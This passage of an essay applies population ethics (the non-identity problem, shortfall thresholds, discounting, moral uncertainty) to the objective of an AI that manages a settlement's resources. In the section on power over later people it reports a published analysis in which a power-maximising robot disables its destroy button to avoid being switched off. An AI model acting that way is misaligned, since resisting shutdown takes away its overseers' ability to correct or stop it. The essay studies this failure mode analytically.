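| KEEP | none | – | 0 |
| GROW | 16 | 2 bits | 32 |
| END | none | – | 0 |

KEEP beats SPEND for every minimum above 6 bits. KEEP ties with END for minimums up to 10 bits and loses to END for higher ones.

A critical-level score with c at 8 would let one person's 10 bits make up for another person's 6. The shortfall term does not allow this, which fits a claim to a minimum, because giving Ben more than he is owed does not satisfy Ada's claim.

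Adding up shortfalls shares one fault with a critical level, since the AI would still create one person with no choices (a shortfall of 8 bits) rather than five people with 6 bits each (a total shortfall of 10). Squaring each shortfall before adding corrects this, as the totals become 64 for the one person and 20 for the five. Counting how many people fall short would be worse, because the AI could ignore those with nothing and help only those just below the minimum.

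A minimum in bits may also protect the wrong things. Someone could have 256 assured goals that are all ways of decorating a room and still be unable to get enough food. Rights are usually rights to particular things. Archard refers to the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, and the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock's "decent minimum" includes being able to feel pleasure, to learn and to have relationships. A designer could list a few goals that everyone must be able to secure. Such a list would not depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world, but someone would have to decide which goals matter, and measuring power was supposed to avoid that.

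### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham derive something close to a right from their population score P, which falls as the sum of everyone's 2^(−ξ × I) rises, where I is a person's power in bits. Suppose one person and k others have 1 bit of power each, so that each can choose between two assured goals. Suppose an AI then takes away the first person's choice and gives the others any amount of extra power. According to their Corollary 4.1, if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, the others' gains cannot make up for the loss.

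Before the change, each of the k + 1 people adds 2^(−ξ) to the sum, and the sum is at most 1. Afterwards, the person without a choice adds 1 and the others still add a positive amount, however powerful they become, so the sum exceeds 1 and P falls.

This protects a person more when ξ is larger. When ξ is 1, the gains of one other person can never justify the loss, but the gains of two can, if each goes from two assured goals to more than four. When ξ is 2, the gains of up to three other people can never justify it, and when ξ is 10, the number rises to 1,023. To protect one person against gains to the other 8 billion people alive, ξ would have to be about 33.

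Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But a right does not normally lapse because one more person would gain from its violation. A designer who wanted a right in the ordinary sense would forbid the AI to take away anyone's last choice, however many people would benefit.

The simple shortfall term protects a person's last choice even less. With τ at 8, taking that choice away adds 1 bit to the total shortfall, while raising one other person from 1 bit to 3 subtracts 2 bits, so the AI would make the trade to benefit a single person. The term's advantage over P is that it does not penalize the birth of a person who has at least the minimum.

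### The right to an open future

Bioethicists already debate cases of people whose existence comes with fewer options. Feinberg introduced the *right to an open future* for choices that children cannot yet make, such as a career or a religion. Adults hold these choices in trust and should not close them off before the child grows up. Like an empowerment objective, the right protects options without anyone having to predict which ones the person will want.

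Davis (1997), in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, applies this right to parents with a disability who ask genetic counsellors to help them have a child with the same disability. Most counsellors find such requests deeply troubling. Davis's law journal article of the same title discusses deaf parents who want to make sure they have only deaf children. Davis argues that we should weigh the parents' autonomy against the child's future autonomy rather than the child's welfare, because a deaf child may have a very good life, which makes an objection based on welfare hard to sustain.

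Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple in the United States, chose a sperm donor with a family history of deafness to increase their chance of having a deaf child. Critics of such choices point out that a hearing child of deaf parents can learn to sign and take part in both deaf and hearing culture. Sparrow considers whether parents must give their children both the best lives possible and the widest possible opportunities. Sparrow suggests that understanding how both duties could hold helps explain why a deaf couple might want a deaf child and why others might have reason to respect that wish.

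The right to an open future fits cases of harming an existing child better than cases of choosing which child to conceive. If parents deafened a hearing baby, they would close off options that the child had. A couple who choose a sperm donor in order to have a deaf child do not take anything from that child. Sperm from another donor would have produced a different child, so this one could never have had all the options of a hearing person.

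The right can still apply if it is a right to enough options, not to the most that anyone could have had. But then the couple's choice violates it only if deaf people typically have too few options, which is very hard to believe. Ada's case also depends on the minimum, τ. If τ is 5 bits, her future is open enough, and she has no complaint about SPEND even though another person would have had sixteen times as many assured goals.

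### Power over people who come later

People can have many options and still live at someone else's mercy. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Kavka, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract. If the owner is kind and lets the slave do almost anything, the slave might have 12 bits of power and no shortfall.

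Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit explain the wrong here as *domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life at will and unchecked, even if it never does. A kind owner therefore dominates a slave just as a cruel one does. The slave can object to this power without claiming that another life was possible, so the non-identity problem does not undermine the objection.

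The claim that one generation dominates another is harder to defend. Most of the people who benefit from SPEND will be dead before their successors grow old, and the dead cannot interfere with anyone. While alive, they do have unchecked power over what their successors will inherit, but every generation has that power, so the charge of domination would apply to KEEP as well. The charge has more force against something that outlasts the people who set it up, such as a law their successors cannot repeal or an AI they cannot switch off.

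An empowerment objective could itself lead to such an AI. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its pause button and its destroy button. In their numerical example, a person has a baseline power of 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without. If the robot expects the person to pause it less than about one time in eleven, it leaves the pause button working. But it disables the destroy button unless the chance of anyone pressing it is negligible, because destruction would permanently reduce the person's power.

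Their measure would not classify this as domination. They calculate what each person can attain given what the AI is going to do, so goals that depend entirely on the AI's cooperation count in full. They also say they have not investigated people's ability to influence one another's power.

A designer could instead score people by what they could still do if the AI turned against them. Suppose the later people under KEEP would then have 3 bits instead of 10, because the AI manages everything they inherited, while those under SPEND would have 5 instead of 6. With a minimum of 8, the later people's combined shortfall is 20 under KEEP and 12 under SPEND, so the ranking reverses. Heitzig and Potham suggest the milder precaution of making the AI plan as if it might break down or start to minimise human power at any step. This would discourage it from making people dependent, but only slightly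 if the assumed chance is small.

### Whether people can waive the claim

Ada may be glad to exist. Parfit thinks people in her position might waive any right that their creation violated, which would leave little to object to. We could even presume her consent in advance, as surgeons do for an unconscious patient who needs a heart operation.

Magnusson replies that the patient already exists and has an interest in surviving, whereas before conception there is nobody whose consent we could presume. Magnusson also thinks that even if we imagined Ada choosing between 6 bits and never existing, her consent would count for no more than that of someone who hands over money at gunpoint. This second reply is weaker, because a robber threatens to make the victim worse off, but never existing would not be worse for Ada.

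Later consent does not obviously justify the operation either. Suppose the patient wakes up and objects for religious reasons the surgeon could not have known about. The surgeon still acted permissibly, given what he or she could reasonably expect. Magnusson infers that later approval is probably not what makes an operation right, since later refusal does not make one wrong.

Harman describes a man who suffered in a Nazi concentration camp but gained such a deep understanding of life that he does not wish he had avoided the camp. His captors still wronged him, so people can have a complaint about an act even if they do not wish it had never happened. The prisoner differs from Ada, though, because he had a right that others could have respected.

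A designer has a further reason not to let waivers cancel a shortfall in power. An AI that runs a settlement can influence what its residents expect. If waivers counted, the AI could improve its score by raising people to be content with very little power.

### When a better-off child was possible

Parfit's strongest argument against these views again uses the cases of Sarah, who can only have a child who will die at forty, and Clare, who could wait and have a child who would not. If Sarah does not violate her child's rights, neither does Clare, because she treats her own child the same way.

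Harman answers with a similar pair of cases. Any child Tammy conceives in the next two months will be deaf, while any child Patty ever conceives will be deaf. In Harman's sense, both women harm their child by conceiving now. But Tammy could avoid the harm by waiting two months, and Patty only by never conceiving. The same harm can be wrong in Tammy's case and permissible in Patty's because the reasons for acting despite the harm differ, as they do for the surgeon.

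This explains how the verdicts can differ, but accepting it means conceding part of Parfit's point. Harman says the benefits to Tammy's child cannot justify the harm because Tammy could have given similar benefits to a different child without the harm. The explanation therefore depends partly on that other child, who never exists.

The shortfall term can be too strict. An AI that can choose only between SPEND and END is in Sarah's position, and adding KEEP puts it in Clare's. SPEND has a shortfall of 8 either way, so the AI avoids it even when no better-off successors are possible. The term can also be too lenient. A good life of forty years may be above any reasonable minimum, in which case the term gives Clare no reason to wait. It may likewise give no reason to avoid Parfit's Lesser Depletion, where later people are still much better off than people are now.

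Above the minimum, the shortfall term scores successors with 9 bits the same as successors with 20. Magnusson offers rights as only a partial solution, to be combined with impersonal reasons if necessary. Conversely, *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* argues that an impersonal principle alone cannot explain what is wrong with polluting the world of future generations. The philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks it matters both how good a distribution is, regardless of who occupies each position, and whether a person is worse off than that same person could have been. The shortfall term also leaves out this second consideration, since it treats cutting a living person's power to 6 bits the same as creating someone with 6.

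A designer might rank the options by shortfall first and break ties by total bits. The ranking for the settlement is then KEEP, END, SPEND and GROW, which many people would accept. If average bits break the tie instead, END comes first.

### The option of creating nobody

The tie between KEEP and END breaks in END's favor if even one future person falls slightly short of the minimum under KEEP, and over many generations somebody almost certainly will. An AI can always satisfy a conditional claim by making sure that nobody exists to hold it.

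The theories behind the term have the same difficulty. Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, argues that Shiffrin's account of harm supports the view that it is almost always wrong to create people, although Shiffrin seems unwilling to accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an enslaved couple whose child would certainly be born a slave. If everyone has a right not to be born into slavery, the couple seem to act wrongly by having a child, which is a harsh judgement on people who cannot escape.

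Harman avoids the general conclusion by allowing two exceptions. Creating someone can be permissible if the harms are not very serious and nobody could be created without similar harms, as with ordinary births. It can also be permissible if the alternative is tragic. Harman thinks that letting humanity die out would be tragic enough to justify serious harms, even counting only the loss to people alive now and to the last generation. A smaller population is not tragic, so the twelve extra people under GROW would not justify choosing it over KEEP.

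To reflect this, a designer could give END a fixed penalty. If KEEP is unavailable, a penalty above 8 bits makes SPEND better than END, and a penalty above 32 bits makes even GROW better. But if one person in each generation falls 2 bits short, the shortfalls add up to more than a 100-bit penalty after fifty generations, and the AI would again prefer to end the settlement.

The designer could instead require the AI to leave some successors and, among the policies that do, choose the one with the smallest shortfall. Like Meacham's rules, this would need a limit on how far the population may shrink, because a single person with 8 bits would satisfy both requirements.

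## What each formulation asks of people alive now

Requiring the AI to leave some successors does not determine how much the people alive now should give up for them. The *present sacrifice* is the total number of bits that present people lose so that later people have more. Under KEEP instead of SPEND, each of the four present people loses one bit, or half their assured goals, so the present sacrifice is 4 bits. Later people gain 16 bits.

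For each formulation, the table gives the largest loss per present person that it permits for the same later gain. It also gives the longest delay it permits before that gain if each present person loses one bit, and its verdict if later people would have 14 bits under SPEND and 18 under KEEP. For the delays, each year that passes multiplies the weight of a gain or loss by 0.99.

| Formulation | Largest loss per present person | Longest delay | Later people at 14 or 18 bits |
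|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow person-affecting | none | – | refuses |
| Total bits, or the simple wide score | 4 bits | 138 years | accepts |
| Wide score with later bits at half weight | 2 bits | 69 years | accepts |
| Inequality-averse score | 5.9 bits | 407 years | refuses |
| Counterpart matching, without END | 4 bits | 138 years | accepts |
| Shortfall below 8 bits | 6 bits | no limit | indifferent |

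The narrow term requires no sacrifice from people alive now, because they are the only people who exist under both options and KEEP gives them less. The total score is higher with the sacrifice if 16 × 0.99^t is more than 4, where t is the delay in years. The gain is four times the loss before discounting, so discounting takes about 138 years to reduce it to the size of the loss.

The inequality-averse score is Heitzig and Potham's, with ξ and η both set to 1. For each person, the AI divides 1 by their number of assured goals, and it tries to keep the sum of the results low. KEEP raises the present people's part of the sum from 1/1,024 to 2/1,024 and lowers the later people's part from 64/1,024 to 4/1,024. The decrease is 60 times the increase, so the AI would wait 407 years for it. If the decrease came at once, the AI would reduce present people from 4,096 assured goals each to about 67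 to obtain it.

By the same score, a sacrifice of one bit is not worthwhile when later people would have 14 bits without it. They would still gain 4 bits each, but people with 16,384 assured goals add so little to the sum that giving them 16 times as many hardly changes it. Their part of the sum falls by less than a quarter of what the sacrifice adds. For a gain of this size, the sacrifice scores better only if later people would otherwise have less than about 11.9 bits, slightly below the present people's 12. The score might therefore not count against Parfit's Lesser Depletion, where later people remain much better off than people are now.

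The shortfall term favors KEEP regardless of delay, but for a different reason. Present people stay above the 8-bit minimum under KEEP, so their loss has no weight, and even a heavily discounted shortfall under SPEND is worse than none. But the term requires only enough to bring later people up to that minimum. A role-based duty like that of Tess, the safety officer, gives the AI a reason to choose KEEP without specifying how to weigh one generation's losses against another's gains.

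### Discounting and inequality in the long-term formula

Heitzig and Potham combine power over time with a formula that has three adjustable numbers:

L = −log₂ of the average, over possible futures, of (sum over steps u of γ^(u − t) × 2^(−η × P(u)))^ρ

Here t is the present step and P(u) is the population score at step u. The AI's discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. It can differ from the factor that discounts a person's own goals. As before, η sets the aversion to inequality between periods, while ρ (rho) sets the aversion to uncertainty.

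The discounting follows from two axioms. Under the first, adding the same opening step to two histories must not change which is better, so the weight must change by a constant factor per step. The second, impatience, requires that factor to be below 1. The remaining axioms allow both a plain discounted sum of P and exponential versions. Heitzig and Potham choose the version with a positive η because they want the AI to reduce inequality between times.

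This choice greatly affects how long a delay the AI accepts. With a plain sum, KEEP lowers P by 1 for present people and raises it by 4 for later people, so the AI accepts a delay of up to 138 years, as it does with total bits. The limit rises to 266 years with η at 0.5, 407 with η at 1 and 718 with η at 2. When later people would have 14 or 18 bits, however, a higher η makes the AI less willing to accept the sacrifice, and it does so only if η is below about 0.46. A designer who raises η to protect the future will therefore get less saving if the AI forecasts that power will grow.

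A forecast of this kind could be wrong, and the score can favor a large sacrifice even when success is unlikely. Suppose KEEP may fail and leave later people with 6 bits. With ρ at 1 and no discount, the AI would ask present people to give up half their assured goals if the chance of success were above 1 in 60. Raising ρ to 2 raises the threshold to about 1 in 33. Under the total score, the chance would have to be above 1 in 4.

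The discount factor limits how much people alive now can be required to give up for the far future. At 0.99 a year and 30 years per generation, all later generations together count for only 2.8 times as much as the present one, however long humanity lasts. At 0.999 they count for about 33 times as much. With no discount there is no limit. If the settlement continued for 1,000 generations of four people, maximizing the total score would require each present person to give up one bit whenever this gave every later person more than a thousandth of a bit. For someone with 64 assured goals, a thousandth of a bit is about one-twentieth of a goal.

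Mogensen (2021) identifies a similar problem in utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Philosophers usually assume that it requires us to transfer resources to people in extreme poverty. Mogensen argues that utilitarianism seems to put improving the long-term future ahead of any obligation to people who are badly off now.

Few philosophers would solve this by discounting. Lloyd (2021) is an exception. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, he defends the claim that nearness in time strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save people, and acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss it. Heitzig and Potham's formula already averages over possible futures, so a designer who used a factor of 0.99 to represent a 1% yearly risk that nobody will be around to benefit would count that risk twice.

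The factor also applies per step of the AI's model, not per year. If a programmer keeps 0.99 but has the model advance one day at a time, an AI using the total score will refuse the settlement's sacrifice once the gain is 138 days away.

Heitzig and Potham's alternative score covers whole lives, and they suggest that life expectancy could inform the discount within each person's life. A designer could start each person's discount at birth, so that the AI would give less weight to a person's old age than to their youth without giving less weight to people born later. The published formula instead starts every discount when the AI makes its choice.

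Heitzig and Potham's proposed limit on reducing long-run power below its present level would rule out both SPEND and KEEP, because present people start with 12 bits and KEEP leaves both generations with less. They concede that such limits may be impossible to satisfy. If later people would have 14 bits under SPEND, the limit would allow SPEND and require no sacrifice from present people.

### Whether the sacrifice is a duty

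An outcome can be better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. *Staking our future* (Mogensen 2019) uses the non-identity problem to separate claims about which outcomes are better from claims about duty. The paper challenges an argument by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that we ought to choose whatever is best for the far future, because our effects on the far future matter most to how good our options are. Mogensen rejects one principle that could support this step, which is that our other duties and freedoms become insignificant when enough is at stake.

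Mogensen also argues that we may not be required to raise the average welfare of future people, because doing so makes no particular person better off. Southan's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of Hiroko, who would be equally content with any of her options. It seems permissible for her to have a mildly happy child rather than no child, and to have no child when she could have a gloriously happy one. If both are true, it is hard to see why having the mildly happy child would be wrong when all three options are available.

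The gloriously happy child may still give her a moral reason. Mogensen uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's power to *justify* an act and its power to *require* one. Saving a stranger at great risk to yourself can justify breaking an important promise, even though you are not required to take that risk. Similarly, creating a very happy person may justify large sacrifices without being required.

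On this view, the gain to later people could justify KEEP but would not require it. Present people would have a right to refuse the sacrifice, though they might get less protection than they expect. If an AI chose to help the far future, that goal might have enough justifying power to excuse neglecting duties to people alive now. Southan adds that those who decline to help the far future lose this excuse and must meet their ordinary duties.

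The weak point is the step from pairs of options to all three. Hiroko is in the same position as Clare, who most people think should wait for a longer-lived child. Meacham's rules also allow a new option to make an old one impermissible. Mogensen has to reject these views, but is no longer in a small minority. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* cites eight works since 2009 that accept that we may create someone with a barely good life instead of someone else with a wonderful one. It then presents a dilemma for person-affecting views that accept this.

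An AI that always pursues the highest-ranked option cannot treat KEEP as better but optional. A designer who agreed with Mogensen could have the AI recommend KEEP but act on it only if people alive now consent.

### Protecting later people through people alive now

People alive now may have their own claims to a world in which later people do well. Carey, a political philosopher, argued in 2022 that we can use such claims to avoid the non-identity problem without solving it. Suppose Albert should not steal from Betty, both because the property is hers and because he promised Charlie he wouldn't. Either reason is enough, so Albert can act on the promise even if he cannot explain what is wrong with theft. Carey calls this *moral overdetermination* and thinks it lets us act well towards later generations while philosophers still disagree about what we owe them.

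Carey attributes these claims to possible parents, who have a strong interest in being able to choose to raise a child with a good chance of a flourishing life. Someone who removes that choice damages the possible parents' interests, even if they would never have used it. A policy that ruins the next generation's prospects therefore wrongs people who already exist and would exist under any policy.

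A measure of power suits this argument because it also counts options that people will never use. Suppose each present person under SPEND can have no child or a child with 6 bits, and under KEEP can also have a child with 10 bits. If the original figures left this choice out and the choice doesn't interact with the rest of the person's life, it adds log₂ 2 = 1 bit under SPEND and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits under KEEP. The difference of 0.58 bits offsets a little over half of the one-bit sacrifice, so a narrow term still ranks SPEND higher. More options for parents could reverse this, but the ranking would then depend on how finely the AI's model divides those options.

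The argument also weakens over longer periods. It applies to damage two centuries away only through a chain of parents, each with an interest in what their children will be able to offer the next generation. Carey accepts that it almost certainly omits our strongest reasons to leave later people a decent future.

The philosopher John Broome has proposed a way to protect the climate without any sacrifice by present people. Greenhouse gas emissions are wasteful because the damage they do is greater than the cost of avoiding it. Present people could cut emissions and cover the cost by investing less in the buildings, machines and other assets that later people would inherit. Later people would receive fewer assets but a safer climate, and would be better off overall. Broome thinks a sacrifice by present people would be better still, but that a plan without one is more likely to be adopted.

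Suppose the settlement finds a plan under which present people keep 12 bits each and four later people have 9 each, instead of 10 under KEEP. Without a discount, the total score ranks the plan equal to KEEP, at 84. With any discount, it ranks the plan higher, because 4 bits go to present people rather than later ones. The plan's inequality-averse sum is 9/1,024, close to KEEP's 6/1,024 and far below SPEND's 65/1,024.

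The plan neither raises nor lowers the narrow term, which still excludes the later people. Broome's approach removes the conflict over who pays, so the designer then needs only a tie-breaker that counts later people. The approach works only while there are other investments to cut, so a settlement with nothing else to pass on cannot finance conservation this way.

### Who counts in the timing of superintelligence

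The choice of whom to count can also change advice about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch an AI that could greatly accelerate science and medicine but might kill everyone. He adopts what he calls a person-affecting stance and counts only people who already exist.

In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if

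(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Waiting can make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal delay of about nine years, by which time the risk is still 19%. The optimal delay can be shorter if progress is slower, because each year of waiting removes less risk, or if progress is faster, because the risk is soon too low to justify waiting longer.

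The answer is very different if later generations count equally. Suppose a successful launch would benefit everyone who lives over the next million years, each year of delay loses one year of those benefits, and nothing else threatens humanity. With the same falling risk, the best delay is about 103 years, and the remaining risk is about 1 in 100,000. On this impersonal view, people alive today would give up the hope of a much longer life, because nearly all of them would die before the launch. Bostrom notes that earlier work, including his own, also found that very long delays can be best on an impersonal view.

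Discounting and concern for the worst off also have different effects in Bostrom's model and the settlement. In Bostrom's model, the distant benefits go to present people, so discounting them makes a long life less attractive and favours delaying the launch, unless life afterwards is also much better. In the settlement, discounting favours using resources now. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch in Bostrom's model, because the old, sick and poor have the most to gain and the least time to wait. In the settlement, it leads the AI to require more from present people when later people are the weakest.

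In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, which he finds out of character for a philosopher whose earlier work helped found longtermism. Many living people care about future generations, and the model leaves this concern out. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, such as an old person's love for a grandchild, but argues that it roughly cancels out because the young also care about the old. Haggstrom points out that this argument covers only people who already exist.

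Haggstrom's other objection is that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before risking everyone's life, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning this. Requiring consent would protect living people from a gamble they reject, but people who do not yet exist cannot vote. The impersonal objection would remain even if most living people wanted the gamble.

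Other readers welcomed the paper because they think the interests of billions of living people should outweigh speculation about the distant future. One critic pointed out that killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would also count as an improvement under the simplest model, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. In its defence, this model measures only life expectancy, and later versions allow for diminishing returns and for who gains. The objection concerns only living people, so a designer who accepts the narrow view still has to decide how to share gains and losses among them.

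Bostrom says in the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set the impersonal analysis aside for reasons of length and that the best timeline overall depends on factors the paper omits. An AI with a narrow term would instead treat the calculation for existing people as the whole answer.

### Giving victimless harms less weight

A designer could give some weight to both standpoints. On a *two-tier* view, a loss counts in full if it makes a particular person worse off and at a lower weight w if it does not. For SPEND and KEEP, w works like the discount on existential bits, so the AI asks for the sacrifice only if w is above 0.25. It accepts a delay of up to 69 years if w is 0.5, but only 18 years if w is 0.3.

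The weight also changes over time, because some children born soon after the choice would have existed anyway. The next table compares the average two-tier weight with a yearly discount factor of 0.99. It uses the earlier model of how fast a policy changes who exists, with 30 years per generation.

| Generation after the choice | Share who exist either way | Two-tier weight, w = ½ | Discounted weight |
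|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 48% | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 21% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The two-tier weight falls for about 180 years and then stays at one half, while the discounted weight keeps falling towards zero. A two-tier AI would therefore still give weight to the distant centuries in the Depletion case. But two-tier weighting would not limit how much people alive now could have to give up for an endless future, because half of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

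This view gives present people some protection without ignoring everyone else, which matches the way many people think. It conflicts with Parfit's No-Difference View, so readers who judged his two medical programmes equally worthwhile have a reason to set w at 1.

A lower weight also gives an AI a perverse incentive to change which children are born. Suppose a convenient policy would leave four children with 4 bits less power each, without affecting who is born. The loss counts as 16. If the AI also changes when their parents conceive, four different children are born with the same low power, and the loss counts as only 8 because none of them would otherwise have existed.

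To remove this incentive, the designer could apply the lower weight to everyone not yet conceived when the AI chooses, whether or not they would have existed anyway. But then the AI would also give half weight to ordinary injuries to these people, such as the child's wound in Parfit's broken-glass example.

### Weighting the formulations by credence

The weight w says how much victimless harms matter. A designer may instead be unsure whether they matter at all. One approach assigns each formulation a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and scores each option by its average:

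expected score = sum over formulations of (credence × score on that formulation)

Suppose the designer has credence p in the total score and 1 − p in the narrow term. KEEP is 12 bits better than SPEND on the total score and 4 bits worse on the narrow term, so the AI chooses KEEP if 12p > 4(1 − p), or p > ¼. The threshold for w is the same. A designer who is 30% confident in the total score will build an AI that treats SPEND and KEEP as a two-tier AI with w = 0.3 does.

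Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that this method can let the total view dominate when populations are large, even at a low credence. The stakes grow with the number of people affected on the total view, but not on some rival views. If KEEP gave 4 more bits to each of n later people, the AI would choose it whenever p was above 1/n. With 4,000 later people, the AI would choose KEEP even if it had only 0.1% credence in the total score and 99.9% in the narrow term. Critical-level views can dominate in the same way, since their scores also grow with population.

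The result depends on treating one bit on one theory as equal to one bit on the other. A designer could instead rescale the scores so that each theory's best and worst options are equally far apart. With only SPEND and KEEP available, the AI would then follow whichever theory had more than half the credence, however many later people there were. This prevents one theory from dominating the other, but it also gives a choice affecting four later people as much weight as one affecting four billion. Adding a very bad third option could also change the scale, and therefore whether the AI chooses SPEND or KEEP.

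In a *moral parliament*, each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain over what to do instead of adding up scores. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* for a parliamentary approach to AI alignment and suggest ways to develop and test it. In the settlement, narrow delegates would have no reason to oppose a plan like Broome's, because it requires no sacrifice from present people. Delegates for the total score would support it, because it is 12 bits better than SPEND. If only SPEND and KEEP were available, the delegates would have less to trade, and the outcome would depend on the voting rules.

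### Impossibility theorems and uncertain objectives

A designer who trusts no single theory may still want an objective that respects a few firm judgements. But several theorems in population ethics prove that no single ranking can satisfy certain sets of plausible judgements. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), applies these theorems to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He argues that such a system should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, because any complete and consistent ranking must violate some strong moral intuition.

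Parfit's *mere addition paradox*, which uses the same steps as the earlier argument for the repugnant conclusion, shows how the conflict arises. Consider three populations:

- A: four people with 12 bits each
- A+: the same four people, plus four others with 4 bits each
- B: eight people with 8.5 bits each

As in that argument, A+ seems no worse than A, and B seems better than A+. Yet A seems better than B, where everyone has less than a tenth as many assured goals as in A. No consistent ranking can include all three judgements, so an AI that ranks every outcome has to contradict one of them.

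Eckersley recommends building uncertainty into the objective. The AI could use a *partial ranking*, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or a set of complete rankings with a probability for each. He proves that the impossibility theorems then become uncertainty theorems, which set a minimum on the AI's uncertainty.

The minimum comes from a short calculation. Suppose n judgements cannot all be true. Every complete ranking violates at least one of them, so the AI's probabilities that each judgement is violated must add up to at least 1. At least one judgement must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. In the example n is 3, so the AI cannot be more than two-thirds confident in each of the three judgements. If ten judgements conflict, the AI could be 90% confident in each.

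This bound shows how much doubt consistency requires, but not which judgement to doubt or what to do about it. If the AI averaged the scores from its different rankings, the total view could still dominate. Eckersley notes in passing that one theory can swamp another in this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists his paper among criticisms of the wider assumption that a reward or utility function can represent human preferences well enough for an AI to optimise it.

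With a partial ranking, the AI might put one option above another only when no formulation the designer takes seriously ranks it lower. If those formulations were the narrow term and the total score, the AI would prefer Broome's kind of plan to SPEND, because one ranks them equal and the other ranks the plan higher. It would leave SPEND and KEEP unranked and could refer the choice between them to the residents.

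Referring the choice to the residents tends to favor SPEND, because they would have to make the sacrifices KEEP requires, and if they cannot agree, the settlement will probably go on using its resources as under SPEND. A designer who wants the AI to defer to people alive now should therefore also decide what it does while they are deciding. It could, for instance, preserve enough resources to keep KEEP possible, though this would also require a temporary sacrifice from present people.
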